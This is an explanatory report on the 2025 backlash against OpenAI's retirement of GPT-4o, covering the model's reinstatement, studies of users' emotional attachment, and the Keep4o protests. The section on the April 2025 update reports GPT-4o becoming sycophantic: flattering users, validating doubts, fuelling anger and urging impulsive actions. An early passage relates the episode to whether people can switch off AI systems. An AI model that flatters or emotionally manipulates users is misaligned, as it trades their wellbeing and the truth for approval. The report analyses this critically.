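# The user backlash against the retirement of GPT-4o in 2025

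## What OpenAI removed in August 2025 and how it came back

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and used to run its chatbot, ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, some because their work depended on the model and some because they had come to regard it as a friend or a partner. OpenAI promised within about a day to bring it back for subscribers, and did so within the week. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026 and did not reverse that decision.

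ChatGPT is the application, and the model is the part that writes the answers. OpenAI can replace the model without changing how the application looks. The default model answers users who have not chosen another. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was the default for 451 days, longer than any other model in a comparison that leaves out the original ChatGPT model. Subscribers could choose a different model from a menu called the model picker.

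Few users switched from the default model. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the software blogger Willison (2025) thought the model picker was so badly designed that many people stayed with the default. Figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published on 10 August, reproduced by Willison (2025), point the same way. Before GPT-5, 7% of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, and under 1% of free users used a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, on a given day. This is a rough measure because it misses anyone who picked an older non-reasoning model. Still, for most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, using ChatGPT must have meant using GPT-4o.

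The episode matters beyond consumer software because it bears on the switch-off objection, a common reply to warnings about dangerous AI. According to this objection, such a system is no great threat because people can turn it off. This assumes that whoever controls the system will be free to do so. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o but reversed the decision within a day, after people who depended on the model objected.

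### Four levels of withdrawal

OpenAI described its 7 August change as retiring its older models. Retiring a model means withdrawing it from a service, which a company can do to different degrees. It can stop making the model the default, so that only people who choose the model get it. It can remove the model from the model picker, so that nobody can select it in ChatGPT. It can also remove the model from the API, the paid interface through which developers' programs use models outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's customers cannot use a model that is gone from both. The most drastic step is to delete the weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model and that a computer needs to run it. A company can reverse the other steps if it has enough spare hardware, but it cannot restore a model after deleting the weights unless a copy survives.

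In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model and removed it from the model picker for most users. The model stayed in the API, and Willison noted on 8 August that OpenAI had announced no plan to end it there. TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch* warned that API access would not last long either, but Fortune (2026) found people still using the model that way six months later. Developers could choose between fixed, dated snapshots and chatgpt-4o-latest, which followed the version in ChatGPT and had been available since at least March 2025, according to Wu. A determined user with some technical skill could therefore pay to keep talking to much the same model outside the ChatGPT application.

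OpenAI did not delete the weights either, and it still ran the model for developers and inside ChatGPT. Below the list of retired models in its 7 August release note, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o still powered Voice mode, the feature for spoken conversation. devicebase (2025), a site that collects update notices, keeps a full copy of the note. People began that day to write about GPT-4o as though it had died, but they had lost it only in typed conversation.

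OpenAI has since continued to treat ChatGPT and the API separately. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time in February 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* for that month record no change to the API at that point.

### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI's broadcast introducing GPT-5 began at 17:00 UTC on Thursday 7 August, according to the announcement in *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a thread on the company's own forum. About thirteen minutes in, a presenter turned to the new model's writing and mentioned in passing that OpenAI would be "deprecating all of our previous models", which means marking them for removal. The presenter said the old models deserved a proper goodbye, so the team would ask both GPT-4o and GPT-5 to write a heartfelt but hopeful eulogy for the previous ChatGPT models.

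Wu describes this as OpenAI asking GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. The transcript of the broadcast, *LIVE* (2025), supports a milder version. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were both asked for a eulogy to the whole line of earlier models, including GPT-4o. The presenter read out GPT-4o's attempt, which the team had loaded beforehand, as the weaker of the two and called one of its lines "rather generic". GPT-5's opening ("Friends, colleagues, curious strangers who became regulars") earned praise for its rhythm. The presenter concluded that using GPT-5 felt more like chatting with "your high IQ and EQ friend". The comparison was set up to make GPT-5 look like the better writer, and it also told viewers who were fond of GPT-4o that the model was being retired.

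In its release note for the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI listed eight models for retirement: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.5, and four reasoning models. Old conversations would stay, but each would reopen in what OpenAI judged the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Chats with the reasoning model o3 would continue in GPT-5-Thinking, for example, and chats with GPT-4o in GPT-5. Users who returned to a GPT-4o conversation therefore found their history intact, but a different model wrote the next reply. OpenAI has since removed the list from its *ChatGPT release notes*, where the entry for that day now covers only the arrival of GPT-5 and the features that came with it.

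Ordinary users got no notice period. Willison wrote that the older models became unavailable in an account as soon as it received GPT-5. Software companies usually mark an old version as deprecated first, warn its users and point them to an alternative, and remove it only later. Research on programming interfaces that Wu reviews recommends this practice. In the same release note, OpenAI gave thirty days' notice for Standard Voice Mode, an older way of speaking with ChatGPT. In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on the company's forum, one subscriber claims that customer support confirmed in writing in June that no existing model would be removed when GPT-5 arrived, though only the subscriber's word supports this.

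Not everyone lost access to the older models, though. On launch day, VentureBeat reported that subscribers to Pro, the $200-a-month plan, could keep selecting them for another 60 days. OpenAI had also told Team and Enterprise customers, before any protest began, that they would have a "legacy models" setting, according to BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade*. An OpenAI help page explains how the administrator of a business or university workspace could turn on GPT-4o for a limited period while staff adapted. Free users and Plus subscribers, who were private individuals rather than organisations, lost the model outright on 7 August. OpenAI was probably able to act so fast the next day because it already had a control for showing older models and only had to open it to Plus accounts.

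GPT-5 also changed how ChatGPT chose a model. Until then a user picked a model, or accepted the default, and that model answered. GPT-5 in ChatGPT is a group of models behind a router, which decides which model answers each message. Citing OpenAI's documentation, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) lists a main model and a smaller, faster one, with "thinking" versions for harder problems. The router sends simple questions to a quick model and difficult ones to a slower model that reasons first. Altman had called the old picker a "very confusing mess", and the router was meant to replace it. In *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, an interview with the technology site The Verge, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave the same reason for removing GPT-4o, saying that OpenAI wanted to simplify the choice for its users,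 the vast majority of whom only ever used the default.

Then the router broke. Altman admitted the next day, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, that the "autoswitcher" had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He said OpenAI was also adjusting the decision boundary, the router's rule for separating easy messages from hard ones.

The breakdown makes the first day's reaction hard to interpret, because anyone who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on 7 August may well have been using a GPT-5 that was not working properly. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) collected complaints about the new model's curt replies, tasks it could not complete, usage limits that ran out too soon and its lack of personality. A repaired router and higher limits would have resolved a good part of these complaints but done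 little for people who missed GPT-4o's tone. OpenAI agreed to bring GPT-4o back the same day it announced the repair, so subscribers never spent a week with a working GPT-5 and no GPT-4o, and nobody can say how much of the anger would have faded by itself.

### From a Reddit reply to the model picker

On Friday 8 August, Altman and several colleagues held a public question-and-answer session about GPT-5 on Reddit. GPT-4o came up more than any other subject, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. When one user wrote that GPT-5 was wearing the skin of a dead friend, Altman called this an "evocative image" and said that OpenAI was "working on something now". He told another user, who wanted GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 kept alongside the new model, that the company was looking into it. He also defended GPT-5 as the better model in every respect, though many in the thread disagreed (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI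 Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*).

In the same session, Altman wrote, "We are going to bring it back for plus users," and added that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. Willison, who was updating his blog post as the news came in, noted at noon Pacific time that Altman had written this six minutes earlier, just under 26 hours after the launch broadcast began. A post on X the same day repeated the offer to Plus users alongside other fixes: double the usage limits for GPT-5, a clearer indication of which model was answering, and an easier way to call up the slower reasoning. VentureBeat and MacRumors reported the news that day.

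Some reports date the reversal two days later. Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored* quotes a Gizmodo report of 10 August in which Altman announces the return of the older models "Sunday", after 72 hours of revolt, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* gives the same day. The dated statements show that the decision came earlier, though the model did reach users over the weekend. The subscriber's *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o* has it appearing in some users' accounts on 8 and 9 August, and BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* also places its arrival on the Plus plan at the weekend. Altman also posted on Sunday about higher limits for the reasoning models, and reporters may have combined his earlier promise with that announcement.

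At this stage, subscribers still had to turn on "Show legacy models" in the settings to use GPT-4o, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. On Tuesday 12 August, OpenAI put the model back in the picker by default for all paid users. A second option, "Show additional models", brought back o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 remained limited to Pro subscribers because, Altman wrote, it "costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025), published on the 13th, treats this step as the restoration, which gives a third date for a process that had by then taken five days.

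VentureBeat wrote on 12 August that GPT-4o was once again a "default option" for paying users. OpenAI had restored it to the model picker, where it now appeared by default, but had not made it the default model again. Subscribers who didn't choose a model still got GPT-5.

Altman pledged with the announcement that "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice," but he didn't specify how many days. He hadn't promised on Reddit to keep the model permanently either, and had said from the start that its future depended on usage. Both points mattered later, when OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the second retirement.

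Free users, who could use GPT-4o up to a usage limit until 7 August, did not get it back. Altman first promised its return to Plus users, and the 12 August announcement covered "all paid users". Only paid plans now had the model picker, so free users could not select the old model when the default changed. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that the $20 subscription left "a lot of vulnerable users in the lurch". The closest free users came to a concession was on 15 August, when OpenAI made GPT-5's standard manner "warmer and more familiar" after complaints that it was too reserved. The change amounted to small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and OpenAI expected it to feel subtle.

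### What OpenAI said had gone wrong

On 8 August Altman wrote that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", and that no single model suited everybody. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a longer post that he published on X at the end of the weekend. He wrote there that some people's attachment to particular AI models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology, and added in parentheses that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw old models that users "depended on in their workflows".

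That sentence combines instrumental dependence with emotional attachment. Users who depend on a model in their workflows have built work or routines around it and must rebuild them when it goes. The stronger attachment Altman was describing is relational, an emotional bond with a model that the user treats as a friend, partner or confidant. The mistake he admitted in the parenthesis concerned the first kind, though the second had struck him as new. He also gave no measurements to support his comparison with earlier technology. The comparison was his impression, and he had both an unusually good view of the users and a commercial interest in them.

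He also wrote that OpenAI had been following this attachment closely for the past year or so. That seems inconsistent with what he and his colleagues said around the same time. Turley told The Verge that the level of attachment to GPT-4o had been surprising. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes a dinner with reporters on Thursday 14 August, where Altman said the company had assumed almost everyone would be happy to get a better model and had not considered the bond some users had formed with the old one. Perhaps the people who tracked attachment were not the people who planned the launch.

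"I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," Altman said at that dinner, as Fortune (2025) quoted him from The Verge. He and Turley regretted how OpenAI had removed the model. Altman said it had happened "suddenly", and Turley called it "a miss" not to have kept offering GPT-4o "at least in the interim". Neither said that OpenAI should not have retired the model, and outside observers who sided with users about notice mostly agreed with them on that point. Daring Fireball thought paying customers could reasonably expect a warning, but not permanent access to old models. Platformer asked for at least several months' notice, except when a model threatened catastrophic harm.

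Altman told the reporters that API revenue had roughly doubled in the first 48 hours after the launch, though that money comes from developers, not from the subscribers who were threatening to cancel. He said people with intense relationships to a single model were "a very small percentage" of users but gave no figure. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, so one in a thousand would be 700,000 people. Altman also said he had felt "not an ounce" of grief for GPT-4o.

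## How people came to depend on GPT-4o

People's attachment to GPT-4o, which surprised OpenAI, came partly from its training, because the company trained it in part on what people liked. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the procedure. OpenAI starts with a pre-trained model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. It fine-tunes this model on example answers, written by people or other models, that show what a good reply looks like. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

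The reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. In simplified form, the total score is a weighted sum of these signals, with weights chosen by OpenAI. If flattery raises an answer's weighted score for user approval more than it lowers the one for accuracy, training will favour the flattering answer, even though nobody intended this.

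Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Training on user ratings encourages it because people rate responses immediately. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for a bad business plan may click thumbs-up, and the rating stays in the data after the business fails. Warmth is different, since a friendly model can still tell users that they are wrong. But a rating records only that the user was pleased, so training on ratings tends to increase both warmth and sycophancy.

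Users' approval also influenced which versions OpenAI released. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the company released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. The last step in its review of a new version was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the version to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it.

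### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing one of these updates on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish how much each change contributed.

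The new version flattered users, but it also had more worrying effects. According to OpenAI, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Before release, OpenAI tested the update offline on fixed sets of problems covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. The A/B test results were also positive, but that test measured whether people liked the model, which made it badly suited to detecting sycophancy.

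Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and several worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the encouraging numbers from users over the testers' impressions, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff could see a problem with the model's behaviour. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The company's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May.

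In that second account, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update, because it had expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. It also promised to announce even small changes to ChatGPT's models. Three months later, it withdrew GPT-4o from ordinary users without advance notice.

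After the rollback, GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until 7 August, in the earlier version that OpenAI had restored. The added reward signal therefore cannot explain much of the attachment that people expressed in August, since the version trained with it had been fully available for only three days when the rollback began. The episode does show how far a modest change in the rewards could shift the model's manner. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced" than the one it had just withdrawn, but the restored version's training had also rewarded answers for pleasing users.

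### Memory, voice and time

ChatGPT's memory feature carries details from one conversation into later ones, so users don't have to explain a divorce or a half-finished novel again. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. For users who treated the model as a confidant, memory would also have made separate conversations feel like one continuing relationship. Old conversations remained in ChatGPT after 7 August, which may be why GPT-5 felt to some people like a stranger in a friend's place.

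In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 automatic classifiers to detect emotional cues. Each used a language model to check for one specific cue, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. In nearly 400,000 conversations from late 2024, most of the cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. This may be because people with something personal to discuss prefer to speak, so the difference doesn't show that voice itself makes conversations more emotional.

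The same group ran an experiment that can separate the two explanations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to use text or voice. Among participants who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those using voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those using text, but this advantage faded with heavier use. Voice may have made some people's bonds with the chatbot more vivid, but there is little sign that it created them.

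Time probably mattered more, and GPT-4o was the default model for 451 days. In a twelve-week study cited by Wu, 25 users of Replika, a companion app, generally formed bonds with the chatbot gradually through continued conversation, though they differed greatly in how much they disclosed about themselves. Instrumental dependence also takes time to build. People who work with one model every day learn how to phrase requests and what responses to expect, but they cannot be sure this knowledge will carry over to another model.

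OpenAI updated GPT-4o five times under the same name, so someone who felt they had known it for over a year had talked to several versions. The August change, by contrast, came with a new name, a public announcement and a eulogy.

### How common emotional reliance is

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in autumn 2024. One of the researchers described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find", according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which reproduces reporting by The New York Times.

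In their study of real use, Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers over more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. They compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's live spoken conversation, with "power users", who had been among its thousand heaviest users on at least one day. They looked more closely at the some 6,000 power users who wrote mostly in English. Even in this group, most people almost never produced a given emotional cue. Only about the top tenth did so regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

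The same researchers received 4,076 replies to a survey in November 2024. Only a minority of users regarded ChatGPT as a friend, in the random sample and among power users. But both groups appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and power users reported slightly more distress at them. So OpenAI had some warning, nine months before it withdrew GPT-4o, that users might react badly to a change of model. The survey was biased because people chose whether to answer it, and a study of voice users cannot show how common attachment was among people who typed.

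The experiment by Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o itself. They asked 2,539 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the experiment. There were nine groups, one for each combination of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). After the first week, average emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. By the end, participants who had spent more time per day with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it.

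The researchers did not assign the amount of time people spent with the chatbot, so the result does not establish that GPT-4o made them lonely. Lonely people may have talked more because they were lonely. There was also no comparison group without a chatbot. More surprisingly, heavy users given non-personal topics became more dependent than heavy users who could discuss whatever they liked. Emotional dependence apparently did not require intimate conversation, which makes instrumental dependence and relational attachment harder to distinguish in practice than in theory.

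Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing comparison in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, which randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness by a small but statistically significant amount, and the difference remained two weeks after people went back to AI. Those who took the longer break also met more people in person, in some cases because they asked others for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. Of the participants, 84.4% named productivity as their main use. The result may not apply to people who grieved for GPT-4o, who lost one particular model against their will and might never have volunteered to give it up.

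OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the most direct estimate of how many people are strongly attached to ChatGPT. It found potentially heightened emotional attachment in around 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so Platformer calculated that this meant 1.2 million people. If the share was the same at other times, it would be about 1.05 million of the 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 1.35 million based on the more than 900 million that OpenAI reported in February 2026.

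These numbers could be much too high or much too low. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method change the result considerably. If its detection system wrongly flagged one unattached user in a thousand, those errors alone would amount to 0.1% of all users, two thirds of the reported figure. The system will also have missed some attached users. The estimate dates from October, when GPT-5 had been the default for over two months, so it does not measure attachment to GPT-4o at the time of its removal.

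OpenAI looked for signs such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Someone who enjoyed talking to GPT-4o every evening, kept up with friends and was upset to lose it would not necessarily count. The figure of about a million therefore better estimates how many people had an attachment that might be harming them than how many would miss the model.

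Personal use in the looser sense is much more common. In a poll cited in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Both figures can be right, because many people can raise a personal matter occasionally while most of their messages are about other things.

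### Whether the newer models were colder

Many of those who wanted GPT-4o back called its successors cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested whether GPT-4o had been more empathic. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six of the kind people have with AI companions. Each had ten user messages, which stayed the same whatever the model answered. The researchers ran every conversation five times with each of three models: GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the smallest of the GPT-5 models they could have chosen to represent a free user's experience. An AI judge scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The table gives the average scores for three of these.

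| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models were clearly better at crisis detection, which means recognising that a user is in danger. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini never went below 7.8. GPT-4o did better on advice safety because it more reliably left medical questions to professionals.

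Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misidentified what they had lost. They argue that GPT-4o was less predictable, so it sometimes gave a strikingly perceptive answer, and that people remember such answers better than typical ones. This is plausible but thinly supported. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only a little more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either, yet o4-mini did not become a favourite. The study also had no human participants, so it could not test what anyone remembered.

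The result has other limitations. The judge was a product of the first author's company, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human experts. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for one to stand out. The researchers reached the models through the API, so GPT-4o had no history with the user to draw on. They also told every model to "be warm", which would tend to reduce the difference users were complaining about. The comparison also left out full GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o.

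The study is decent evidence that newer models, when asked to be supportive, can recognise and acknowledge feelings about as well as GPT-4o. It does not show that people imagined the coldness, because they were reacting to ChatGPT's default tone and answer length. OpenAI accepted within about a week of the launch that GPT-5 was too reserved.

OpenAI later deliberately made its default model less accommodating of emotional reliance. Clinicians compared the models' answers to 507 difficult conversations involving such reliance and found that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. In one example that OpenAI published, a user says that they prefer talking to AIs over real people, and the model replies that it is there to add to the good things people give the user, "not replace them". A clinician may well see this as the more caring reply, but a user who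 regards the model as a partner could easily hear it as a rejection, and an empathy score would not capture that difference.

### Grief at other chatbots

People had mourned chatbots before GPT-4o. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), a Reuters report, describes a man who had spent three years with a Replika companion named Lily Rose and considered himself married to her within the app. Early that month she began to rebuff him. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that other users described their companions as cold, hollow or lobotomised. The app and the character's name remained, much as ChatGPT did in August 2025.

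Anna Tong of Reuters reported that, within two months of the change, Replika offered everyone who had signed up before 1 February 2023 the option of switching back to the earlier version. Newer customers did not get this option. Replika had therefore changed its chatbot and, after an outcry, restored the old version to some users more than two years before OpenAI did the same.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared the two episodes. As Boles reports, they collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and the 30 days after each change, and classified them by mood, dominant emotion and expressions of loss. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness or anger over a loss became more common on both forums. Users of both products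 wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

The stronger reaction among Replika users makes sense because Replika sells companionship, while ChatGPT is a general assistant. Some of the increase on the ChatGPT forum must also have come from people who were annoyed by GPT-5's broken router and usage limits and had no bond with GPT-4o. The posts that expressed an attachment-related loss are more informative. About 15% of them on the ChatGPT forum and 20% on the Replika forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas cautioned that these are linguistic markers, not diagnoses, and that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users. He thinks attachment to an AI is risky because it leaves people open to harm from whatever the company does next, but he does not regard it as a problem in itself.

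Advance warning does not prevent the grief. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, its users had a few days' notice, so they could say goodbye, Scientific American reported. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, put open-ended questions to 58 of them shortly before and after the closure. Most experienced it as a death, either metaphorical or literal. Many had worked out with their companion how to handle the ending, and most coped by saving its personality in some form and trying to recreate it on another platform. Others took it more lightly, and a few were merely disappointed, according to Syracuse University. All the respondents were willing to write about their loss, so their responses don't show how common each reaction was among Soulmate users.

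In 2026, users in China also lost AI companions, in their case because of government rules. The rules, which took effect on 15 July, banned services that "induce emotional dependence", and Sixth Tone reported that two large chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, dropped their companion features that day. Qwen's disappeared immediately. Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app before permanently deleting them, but the two apps did not share servers. One user, Li, had bonded with a character based on Scaramouche from the video game Genshin Impact, and regarded him as a complete person with his own preferences and pride.

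## What the protesters said and asked for

Soulmate's users could only say goodbye or try to recreate their companions elsewhere, but OpenAI was still running GPT-4o and could put it back in ChatGPT. GPT-4o's users called for its return on X under the hashtag #keep4o, which gave the Keep4o campaign its name. The campaign continued after the model returned in August 2025 and became much busier when OpenAI announced the second retirement in January 2026.

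The protest's size depends on what one counts. A petition circulating since 2025 had 21,900 signatures by mid-February 2026, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). Change.org's *4o* page later gave a total of 23,689 supporters. Wu counted 6,270 accounts that posted under the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one for every 110,000 of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the start of that period.

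Many more people used GPT-4o than campaigned for it. In January 2026 OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* put that at around 800,000 people, but it applied the daily share to weekly users, so the real figure was probably lower.

Campaigners also raised GPT-4o during Altman's public appearances. The Decoder reported that questions about the model outnumbered all others when he took questions on a livestream in October 2025. While recording a podcast with him in February 2026, a host remarked that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat, according to Fortune.

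Some of their demands were modest. The petition *Let Users Choose* asked for GPT-4o as an optional "legacy" model and stressed that its signers supported developing new models. *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, a smaller petition from paying users, objected that OpenAI was passing conversations begun with GPT-4o to GPT-5. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) went much further. It demanded that OpenAI restore access, publish the model's weights, and issue a public apology, signed by its leaders, for deceiving users and for staff who had mocked them.

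### What people said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the closest reading of the first protests. Lai collected the 1,482 public English-language posts, from 381 accounts, that X's search service returned for the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it with whichever of ten codes applied. About 13% of the posts showed instrumental dependence, 27% showed relational attachment and 6% showed both, while 59% had no code that both researchers agreed on.

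The 13% probably overstates how many people wrote about work. Only 55 posts, under 4% of the total, were coded for productivity. Most of the other posts in the instrumental group must have been coded for feeling valued, confident and understood, which Lai's codebook places under instrumental dependence but other researchers might well call relational. Still, some complaints about work were specific. One user who ran a creative business with GPT-4o as a partner called losing it without notice a huge blow. Others had spent a lot of time learning how to phrase their requests.

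Users who posted about attachment described their companions as individuals. They gave them names such as Rui and Hugh, and Hugh's user regretted not getting to say goodbye. One user wrote that having to use a new model was like meeting a new person.

Nearly half of the posts that showed instrumental dependence also showed relational attachment. In Wu's much larger sample, 63% of the posts that gave practical help or a history of working together as a reason for keeping GPT-4o also gave trust or the relationship as a reason. Debbie Dixon, who signed the main petition, gave both kinds of reason. Dixon has a spinal cord injury and feared a decline in her mental abilities. She wrote that GPT-4o, which she calls Cleo, had got her writing again, and described it as both a professional writing partner and a treasured member of the family.

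### How grief became a demand for rights

Many protesters wrote as though OpenAI had violated a right, although missing a model doesn't by itself give anyone a claim on the company that withdrew it. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, calling this a basic right that the company had taken away. Lai suspected that losing the choice, more than losing the model, had turned private grievances into this kind of protest.

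To test the idea, Lai had a program search every post for fixed words and phrases. One list covered loss of choice and graded phrases as mild ("suddenly changed"), explicit ("no option") or coercive ("forced"). Another covered the language of rights, such as "consent" and "user control", and a third covered grief and betrayal.

Among posts that mentioned lost choice in any form, 27.7% also used rights language, compared with 14.9% of the other posts. Rights language was thus 1.85 times as common in the first group (a risk ratio of 1.85, where 1 would mean no difference). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.28 to 2.68, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The ratio for the language of grief and betrayal was 1.44, but its interval included 1, so Lai found no clear link between that language and mentions of lost choice.

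Lai attributes the pattern to psychological reactance, the urge to resist that people feel when somebody restricts a freedom they thought they had. They want the freedom itself back, as well as whatever they would have done with it. Users who think OpenAI forced the change on them therefore demand a say in the decision, whereas they might only have grieved if they had just thought GPT-4o was gone.

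The explanation is plausible, but the test supports it only weakly. Rights language appeared in 16 of the 31 posts with coercive wording (51.6%). It appeared in 14.6% of the 41 posts with explicit but not coercive wording, no more often than in posts with mild wording or none. Most of the effect therefore comes from a few posts with words such as "forced". Several of these may have had the same author, because ten accounts wrote 28% of the sample, and Lai's confidence intervals don't account for this.

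The word lists may also have produced some of the link. Lai kept the lists separate to avoid this, but one published example of coercive wording is "removed without consent", and "consent" is an example of rights language, so a single phrase could apparently put a post in both groups. Lai also formed the hypothesis while reading the same posts later used to test it.

Lai's check of the method provides better evidence. The two researchers also judged by hand whether each post mentioned lost choice, and the word list caught only about a tenth of the posts in which they found it. Lai's published accuracy figures imply that the researchers found a complaint about lost choice, or about a change made without warning, in roughly 45% of all posts. They used a different coding scheme for attachment, so the comparison is loose, but the way the change was made seems to have bothered at least as many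 posters as the loss of a companion did.

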